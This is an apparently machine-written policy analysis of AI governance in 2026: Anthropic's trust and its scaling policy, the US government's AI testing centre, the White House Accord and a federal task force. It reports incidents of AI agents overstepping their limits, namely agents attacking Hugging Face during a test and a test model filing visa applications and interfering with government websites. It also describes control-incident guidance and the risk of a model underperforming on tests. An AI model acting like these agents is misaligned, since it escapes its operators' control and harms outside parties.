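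This protects the trustees from investors but leaves them more dependent on the goodwill of the people they supervise. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023, partly because their own money was at stake, and Anthropic's employees would have at least as much to lose. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their financial motive, but they could still be wrong about whether a model is safe.

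For investors, the trust could be too strong. Jesse Fried's warning about directors whom investors cannot remove applies to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. His example of the danger is the Ben & Jerry's dispute, over which seven US states divested almost $1 billion in pension fund holdings. "Basically these people could do whatever they wanted," he told Fortune (2026) about Ben & Jerry's directors. Stockholders who fear an obstinate trust have a legitimate interest in being able to override it. They and the public could better judge the existing override if Anthropic published the majority it requires.

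### Whether the trust can stop a decision

No published document gives the trustees the power to stop a training run, a release or a contract. NDTV Profit similarly concluded that the registration statement describes no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. However, The Wall Street Journal wrote that the trust can block important decisions, in an article that appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The Journal may have meant the trust's publicly documented right to refuse changes to its own share, or a power in the private agreement.

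Anthropic must notify the trustees before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or of a majority of the company's shares. The trustees have also received the company's reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before its release.

If the trustees read such a report and thought the release too dangerous, they could object to management. They could then ask the directors they had elected to raise the matter, and those directors would need four votes on a full board. If their own directors refused, the trustees could replace three of them and try again, but the new directors would still be one vote short. Anthropic could finish a release before the trustees had finished these steps. OpenAI's safety committee has much more direct power because, on paper, it can order the company not to release a model.

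The trust may have more influence than its formal powers suggest. If three directors resigned together over a safety dispute, it would seriously damage a listed company, and management knows this. Liddell and Narasimhan also make up the board's safety and risk committee. However, there is no public case of the trustees changing a decision that management had wanted to carry out.

### The pledge to pause

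Anthropic's strongest promise to stop was in a separate safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required stronger safeguards than the one below it. If a model's abilities got ahead of the safeguards, Anthropic would pause until the safeguards caught up. Under the policy, the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the third level's protections because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

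A complete rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now relies mainly on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safeguards, and on regular Risk Reports about its models. The company dropped its earlier promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

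Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors went ahead. The company also argued that no single developer could meet some requirements of the highest levels, such as protecting a model's weights from a determined foreign government. In 2023 it had hoped that governments would turn policies like its own into law, but few had. Tests were also less decisive than it had expected, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold.

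Critics replied that a promise to pause is useful only when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise as its models were becoming dangerous enough to trigger it. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, welcomed the greater openness but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that clearly calls for action.

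I find it hard to dismiss either side.

A pledge that a company will break under pressure gives false comfort, and it is more honest to admit this in advance. But the old pledge gave employees, trustees and journalists a fixed standard to hold Anthropic to. The new condition is easy to avoid, because frontier developers rarely have a large lead and Anthropic itself judges whether it has one.

Anthropic consults the trustees on revisions to the policy, and the board approves them. The trustees' advice on the February version is not public. Liddell had joined the board earlier that month, so the trust had elected three of the six directors then serving. Those three could not have outvoted the others, but they could have made a dispute very uncomfortable, and no such dispute became public.

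### Whether one company's pause achieves anything

Anthropic and many others in the industry reason that if one developer stops, its rivals will continue and dangerous systems will arrive at almost the same time. The company that stopped would lose revenue, researchers and influence over how governments respond. If it was more careful than its rivals, the world may end up slightly worse off.

This argument assumes that rivals would ignore the pause. But a leading developer that stopped and published its reasons might persuade a government to act, or make it awkward for competitors to continue. The argument also assumes that the company is more careful than its rivals, which every developer can believe about itself. If they all reason this way, none stops, even if each would prefer that all did. OpenAI's employees faced a similar problem of amoral drift when they signed the letter supporting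 Altman.

How far a pause sets a company back also depends on its length. OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 lasted only weeks and evidently did not remove it from the frontier, though a year-long pause might.

The argument is strongest when a rival already offers an equally capable model, which is the situation Google's framework allows for. It is much weaker for accidents during development. Stopping the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face would have prevented the attack regardless of what other companies were doing.

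Anthropic has sometimes held back unilaterally. The Straits Times reported that it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities, and that it told investors it had chosen not to develop image and video generators so it could use the computing power for research and safety. These decisions cost it sales, but much less than halting training would have.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the companies slow down together. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, was starting to happen across the industry. He called for embedded outside evaluators, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised to do the same, while Mark Zuckerberg of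 Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

Coordination is the natural answer to the race argument, because a company that slows down with its rivals does not fall behind them. Embedded evaluators could give each company some evidence that the others were keeping to the agreement. But a voluntary agreement cannot bind a developer that refuses to join, and competitors who agree to limit their output may break US antitrust law. Lasting coordination would probably need a government to permit it, and perhaps to require it.

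Anthropic's registration statement is more cautious than the essay's title. Mowshowitz reads it as ruling out pacing by Anthropic alone, except for the evaluators. He also finds that recursive self-improvement is the company's central business plan, and that the company warns investors it will lose to rivals without it. The two positions are compatible if Amodei expects to race until everyone agrees to slow down. Other developers would still have reason to ask how much work on recursive self-improvement Anthropic would give up, and its trustees have no published power to make it give up any.

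## The US government's AI testing centre

Anthropic's trustees depend largely on the company to tell them how dangerous its models are. Since 2023 the US government has had its own small team to assess this, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Commerce first called the team the AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The team has only ever tested models that anyone could download or whose developers agreed to the testing, though a separate presidential order briefly required developers to report to Commerce.

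### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden signed that order, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) said AI had "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". The reporting duty covered companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and anyone who owned a very large computing cluster. The threshold was only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, which might help someone design a pathogen.

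Biden required these reports under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct and investigate industries important to national defence. The act allows officials to demand information from a company, and wilful refusal is a crime. The order used only this power, so Commerce could not have used the order to stop a model even if a company had reported an alarming test result.

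Critics, mostly Republicans and industry groups, argued that Congress had written the act to keep factories supplying the armed forces, and that Biden was stretching it to supervise software. No court ruled on the question.

In January 2024 the White House said it was already using the act to obtain safety test results. Commerce proposed a permanent rule that September. It would have required developers to report each quarter any covered training run under way or planned for the next six months, and then to answer Commerce's questions about it. The rule was still unfinished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and it never took effect.

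### The institute and its first agreements

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the British government's AI Safety Summit. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became its director in February 2024. By December 2024 the institute ran a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and civil society groups, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unsigned wiki page. No statute established the institute, so the Commerce Department could rename, redirect or close it.

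In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies would give it access to major new models before and after release and work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks. The institute would suggest improvements to the companies. Neither company promised to wait for the institute's opinion before releasing a model.

One of the first models tested under these agreements was OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI gave the institute and its British counterpart, UK AISI, access to o1 before its public release. They jointly compared it with several earlier models in hacking, biological research, and software and AI development, and published the results on 18 December 2024.

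To test hacking, the American team used 40 public exercises in which the model had to find hidden text by breaking into a program or decoding a cipher. o1 solved 45% of them and the best earlier model solved 35%, partly because o1 solved three cryptography problems that no earlier model had. In the other two areas, o1 did about as well as earlier models.

The two institutes did not say how many days they had worked, only that the period was limited, and they warned that more time and resources might have changed their conclusions. This matters because testers can rarely show that a model lacks an ability. A better prompt, or software that lets the model run commands and correct its mistakes, may reveal an ability that a quick test missed.

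OpenAI did not have to act on the results. They became public 13 days after the company released o1, so nobody outside OpenAI and the two governments could have used them to object before the release.

### From safety to standards

The institute stayed in place after Trump revoked the 2023 order, because Commerce did not need it to run a unit of NIST. Kelly left in February 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and rewrote its mission. The department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a shift of emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation.

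The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers. Its page on the NIST website, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, limits testing to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Two other tasks show the new priorities more clearly. The centre assesses foreign AI systems, including whether they contain hidden ways for someone to take control of them, and it represents the United States abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The second task is unusual for a testing laboratory, and a foreign regulator might reasonably wonder whether a favourable report on an American model was part of that effort.

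The change of mission did not end useful testing of American models. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined them with other weaknesses could have taken over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day. The company had a strong incentive to fix them quickly because they exposed its customers. A finding that called for months of delay would be a harder case for voluntary testing.

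The centre's published reports on individual models shifted towards Chinese ones. That September it reported that DeepSeek's models trailed the best American ones and were much easier to trick into obeying malicious instructions. The 2026 assessments of named models on NIST's public pages are also of Chinese models that anyone can download: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Testing these models makes sense because American companies and agencies may use them without knowing their weaknesses, and the centre needs nobody's permission to test them. But the American public learned more from its government about Chinese models than about the models American companies were building.

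### Five developers, two directors

The centre's work became more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also give the centre new models before release, bringing the number of companies with agreements to five. The models would go to TRAINS, a group overseen by the centre and made up of specialists from several agencies, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. The administration did not publish the terms of the agreements or what it would do if a model failed.

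Microsoft wrote in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that, under its agreement with the centre, the two would test the company's frontier models and assess their safeguards. ITPro reported in *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* that they would also look for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse the systems, and develop data sets and procedures that other testers could reuse.

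Within a week the announcement had disappeared from Commerce's website. Reuters found an error page in its place and got no explanation from Commerce or the White House (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal later reported that White House officials had told the centre to remove the announcement while they finished a new executive order (republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). There is no sign that the agreements ended.

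The centre had trouble keeping a director. In April, Commerce put Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in charge, and the White House forced him out four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising where he had worked. The administration was then in open conflict with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use, and the Journal wrote that some officials attributed his removal to that conflict.

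Burns had recently worked for one of the companies he was to test, which raised a legitimate concern that he might favour it or be suspected of doing so. Governments usually deal with this by requiring officials to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer. Excluding everyone with such a background would have left the White House with few people who had ever trained a frontier model.

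Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over later that month and resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been the centre's acting director since then.

### The order of June 2026

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the leading part in testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the procedure that officials had 60 days to design:

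1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and choose the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA.
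3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in important systems, such as power grids or banks, before attackers can use it.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no licence or approval requirement. The administration presented the order as part of a policy of light regulation. According to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the United States leads in AI partly "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Ropes & Gray nevertheless expects that if most large developers take part, the others will come under pressure to join.

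CAISI is not among those the NSA's director must consult, although it was already testing models before their release. The Journal reported that some members of the administration were upset because they thought the order gave the centre's existing work to a new group.

### The halt to public reports

The following week, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the order. The Journal's sources, who were anonymous, said the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of those officials. A White House spokeswoman said only that the whole administration was working closely together. By August, members of Congress were asking for an explanation.

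The halt was only partial. NIST's website lists the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. In July the American and British testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model, before its developer was due to make the weights available for download. Officials may have made exceptions for foreign models, or the ban may have loosened after a few weeks. No comparable report on an American model has appeared since June.

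The administration has not explained the halt in any detail, but there are good reasons to keep some results secret. Criminals could learn from a published report which model to use to break into a certain kind of system. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to do well on them, or to do badly to stay below a threshold. Testing for some dangers also requires classified knowledge. For example, an examiner needs to know what is secret about nuclear weapons to judge whether a model gives useful advice about them, and the intelligence agencies have people who do.

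These reasons support withholding particular details more than they support publishing nothing. The report on o1 gave scores and comparisons without explaining how to attack anyone. Ropes & Gray points out that the criteria for coverage under the June order are classified, so a company may not know in advance whether its model is covered, and outsiders get no chance to comment. The civilian centre could share its methods with other researchers, who could check or improve them. According to Hindustan Times, analysts think that is unlikely to continue if security agencies take over.

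In August, MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that five Democratic senators had called the process a black box and asked for an unclassified account of it. They argued that customers who fear sudden, unexplained restrictions on American models may buy Chinese ones instead. The White House had reportedly finished its voluntary testing framework by then, but had not said publicly what it contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it.

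### Who decided on Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

In the summer of 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. These were the US government's strongest known interventions in the release of AI models.

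The centre had little to do with them. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline, and that officials briefed Fall on what the model could do. But the results apparently had little effect on the decision. The article describes the president's advisers competing for influence, including the former AI adviser David Sacks and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

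It is normal for elected leaders and their appointees to decide whether to restrict a model, since the decision involves trade, diplomacy and defence as well as test results. But if they restrict a model without relying on the tests, its developer cannot tell what to fix to get the restriction lifted, and has less reason to cooperate with the testers.

### Testing that continues out of sight

Two people familiar with the centre's work told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models much as it had under Biden, and the Journal's sources agreed. Its web page covers only unclassified evaluations, while the June order assigns classified ones to the NSA. Nobody outside the government can say how many American models either body has tested since June, or whether any company changed a model as a result.

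The only hints about the quality of the American centre's work come from the developers. Transformer noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Fable and Mythos both describe weaknesses that the British institute had found, but none that the American centre had. This is weak evidence, because the centre may have found nothing, had too little time, or passed on its findings on the understanding that they would stay private.

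The centre's most substantial recent publication is a guide for developers, issued with the NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026. By then the centre was using its third name. Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The renaming seems not to have changed the centre's mission, since its page lists the same tasks as in 2025 with the new term substituted.

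The guide contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. It covers what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes a significant action that nobody instructed and breaks the limits set by its operator. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a company's system is the source of a control incident, whereas in ordinary cybersecurity it is the target of an attack. If an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies count the action as instructed.

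Companies should assume that agents will often find and use any gap in their controls. They should give an agent only the access its task requires, watch its network connections, and be able to shut it down quickly. They should start or resume a test only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. After an incident, they should check that every barrier works before restarting the agents. A careful check before OpenAI resumed its cyber tests in July might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

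The guide also asks companies to share information about control incidents and near misses with the centre and the NSA. If they do, the centre could compare failures across the industry, which no single developer can do. But a company that fears a lawsuit or bad publicity can keep quiet unless a law requires it to report.

### Money and people

Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a government technology fund added about $5 million for the year. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) puts the centre's annual allocation at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer, which counted the loan, puts British funding at almost six times the American figure. Both ratios imply a British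 budget of roughly $80 to $90 million a year. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as the American centre.

Salaries are a bigger problem than these ratios suggest. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July that the people who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted them to join the government for "tours of duty" and agreed that the centre needed more resources to attract them.

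In July 2026 Transformer credited the centre's strong technical reputation partly to Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety and a former OpenAI researcher. Two months later he joined OpenAI's safety committee, giving the company an expert whom the government could hardly replace. Tours of duty would bring more people like him into the centre, but many would presumably come from frontier developers and return to them. The centre would need clear rules on conflicts of interest, which might also have let Burns stay.

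Even a well-funded team would have to develop many of its methods as it went. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. An agent asked to book a flight could make the correct booking but also make a serious mistake along the way, which a tester would find only by reading every step. An agent may take thousands of steps, so checking them requires either a great deal of labour or another AI system.

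The House science committee voted unanimously in June for a bill, H.R. 9363, that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure in an amendment, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the exact amount. According to Transformer, a House rule also capped such bills at $20 million.

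A statute would make it much harder for an administration to abolish the centre quietly, but would not by itself require anyone to read its findings. The version Transformer describes would leave the centre's work much as it is, with more stability and somewhat more money. It would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it new powers. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, because the Commerce Department's job is to promote economic growth and it may not welcome a finding that delays a valuable product.

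### Reporting to the White House

The centre may already answer to a White House office in practice. AP reported on 8 November 2026 that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to such an office, which the article does not identify. AP's sources were two former government officials with knowledge of the discussions, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that Trump had commissioned.

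Critics told AP that political appointees might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, also objected to treating model safety mainly as a matter of national security. He argued that this leads to secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

Other people see an advantage in the arrangement. The centre has often had sound technical results but nobody important to act on them, and closer contact with the president's staff could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. Britain's experience gives this view some support, since the chief technology officer of its institute also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute still publishes its findings.

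An informal line of reporting is still a poor way to get that influence. It leaves Commerce legally responsible for the centre while somebody else directs it, so Congress can't easily find out who ordered what. A director with a statutory term and a duty to publish could work closely with the White House with less risk to the centre's findings. The acting director has neither, and after what happened to Burns, he has little reason to think he could refuse a request.

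Cairncross, who had helped halt the public reports, lost his job in November. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* that the Pentagon's chief information officer would replace him. No one has publicly announced that the centre may resume reporting on American models.

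## The federal regulator Congress did not create, and the White House Accord

The Commerce Department's testing centre has never had the power to block a release. For a while in 2023, it looked as if Congress might create an agency with that power, and Sam Altman was the best-known person asking for one.

### The licence Altman asked for

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. The agency would set safety standards and revoke the licence of any company that broke them. One standard might require that a model be unable to copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent auditors would check whether models complied. Altman also asked the senators not to hold back small companies and open-source projects.

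Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, testified beside him and also wanted an agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM did not want one, and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

Several senators took up the idea. In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for an independent body that would license models like GPT-4. In December 2024 a group that included the Republican Mitt Romney introduced a bill for an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before deployment. Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025, with a bill that would have required developers to put their models through an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them. None of these proposals became law.

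By then Altman had changed his mind. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

### Lobbying, capture and China

The industry's lobbying grew quickly after the first hearing. OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, counted more than 450 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023, about three times as many as in 2022. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favour strict AI rules.

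These figures show how hard companies tried, but not that they killed a particular bill. Congress has also failed for years to pass a general privacy law. Money has come from both sides. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, ran advertisements against a Democratic congresswoman's draft bill in her state.

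Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry comes to shape the rules that are supposed to restrain it. George Stigler argued in the classic 1971 account that established firms often want regulation because a licence keeps new competitors out. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which questions policymakers take up, 13 described direct advocacy, and 10 described influence through academic research. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules or none, a danger that Stigler's theory of licences leaves out. Seventeen interviews can't measure how common any of this is.

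Critics of Altman's 2023 proposal had in mind the danger Stigler described. A licence brings legal fees, audits and months of waiting, which a large company can absorb more easily than a small one. The agency would also have to hire people who understand frontier models, and most of them have worked for the companies it would license. A high compute threshold would partly solve this, because a developer that can afford 10^26 operations can also afford an auditor. It would not help a well-funded newcomer whose model is ready for release but still under review.

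Altman's reversal doesn't fit the simplest version of the criticism, that OpenAI wanted a licence mainly to keep out rivals, because the company had more rivals in 2025 than in 2023. More likely, OpenAI expected some regulation in 2023 and wanted to influence its form, but by 2025 could reasonably hope for almost none.

The other major argument against licensing, which Trump makes, is that a slowdown could give Chinese companies the advantage. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) quotes his intelligence director, Jay Clayton, as saying that "the risk of not being first is high." This is a strong argument against a long American pause that China does not join, but a much weaker one against a review lasting a few weeks. China itself has required companies to register many public chatbots with its internet regulator since 2023, and its developers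 have stayed competitive.

### The Accord's 308 words

On 29 September 2026 Trump invited technology executives to lunch and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The agreement is 308 words long, according to the Associated Press, and Trump called it "almost a constitution".

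The Accord opens with the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the rest, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promises:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It pays particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
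2. An internal team. These employees check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator, who independently assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet to work out common standards. They accepted that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They promised to carry out the four steps whether or not a law required them.

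The first layer is unusual because it covers training. Most of the companies' earlier promises concerned what they would do before a release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in testing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord a significant positive step. That view has some merit, because a company loses little by hiring an auditor at the same time as its main American rivals.

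The Accord's wording leaves almost everything else to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company therefore picks its own auditor and can presumably negotiate what the auditor sees. All the reports go to the company's own directors, and none of the four layers sends one to the government or the public. No layer gives anyone outside the company the power to delay a model.

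The White House also did not explain how it would check that the companies were keeping their word. When the Associated Press (AP) asked, the White House sent a statement about balancing innovation and security that did not directly answer the question. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called the Accord "no substitute for hard law". Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told the AP that the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden had at least included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports.

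The four layers closely resemble the way American companies check their accounts. A listed company has internal controls over its finances, usually an internal audit team, an outside auditor, and an independent audit committee of the board. But the law also makes the company publish audited accounts, and since 2002 a separate body has inspected the auditors and punished bad ones. The Accord copies only the arrangements within the company. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, told the Associated Press that evaluators hired by a company can come under undue pressure from it, which is why auditors have an inspector.

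The fourth layer changes little for two of the signatories, since OpenAI already had its Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic had a safety and risk committee. Meta told the Associated Press that it was refining how its board is governed.

The Accord originally set no dates. On 3 December the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines, which the White House announced and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) listed. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor, and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance. Anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor, but the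 published account includes no penalty for missing a deadline.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, had called for the government's help in pacing the development of AI. Such help could remove the antitrust risk of a slowdown that the companies arranged among themselves. The meetings the Accord provides for are about safety practices, and nothing in its four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

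### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, five days after the Accord, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy. He named it the Super Intelligence Force and put Clayton in charge. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term and became director of national intelligence in July 2026. AFP notes that he has no background in the technology industry.

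His three vice chairs are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The venture capitalist David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government. The force reports to Trump and to Wiles, who is also a member, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

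The force's charter gives it 120 days to report to Trump on AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the possible consequences of too much regulation. It is to look at dangers to banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the charter raises the question of whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their safeguards.

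Officials do not intend the force to become a regulator. They told The Wall Street Journal that it would treat the industry as the main manager of AI's risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The charter calls for better federal responses "under existing authorities", but it also allows Trump to extend the force's work or transfer its functions to a permanent agency. Clayton has cited as a model the way the SEC and the Federal Reserve handle risk. Both agencies have statutory power to inspect and punish firms, so an agency closely modeled on them would go well beyond the Accord.

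The force first met on 15 October and adopted its charter. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the 120 days from that meeting, which makes the report due around 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would give 1 February. By early December, the only results the force had made public were the Accord's new dates.

At its first meeting the force also agreed to commission a separate report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". Sacks co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, and the Associated Press describes the head of Andreessen Horowitz as one of Trump's advisers on science and technology. People who invest in AI know a lot about it, and a report without them might be worse informed, but they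 also stand to lose money if it recommends strict rules. This conflict of interest is much closer to the capture that Wei and colleagues' experts described than to Stigler's licences.

Participants in the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael took on the job of building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches and misbehaving models. Clayton was to run a working group on the Accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who lost his job the following month.

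The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed that its agents had interfered with government websites. The White House replied that notifying the government and repairing the damage were "not optional", and the force's leaders warned all developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But the Accord sets no deadline for reporting an incident, so it is unclear how late is too late. The administration can punish a company it is unhappy with, as it did that summer with export controls on Anthropic's models. But a developer that has to guess what officials will tolerate may report less.

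The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will coordinate prosecutions and civil cases and act as the department's contact with Clayton's force. It will mainly target foreign governments, criminal organisations, fraudsters and others who misuse AI. It will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

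### What the FTC can order

Unlike Clayton's force, the FTC has a statute. The Associated Press reported that, after the White House lunch, the agency confirmed it was investigating whether products from several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, put consumers at risk.

The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Congress wrote these tests for commerce in general, so the commission can apply them to AI without a new law.

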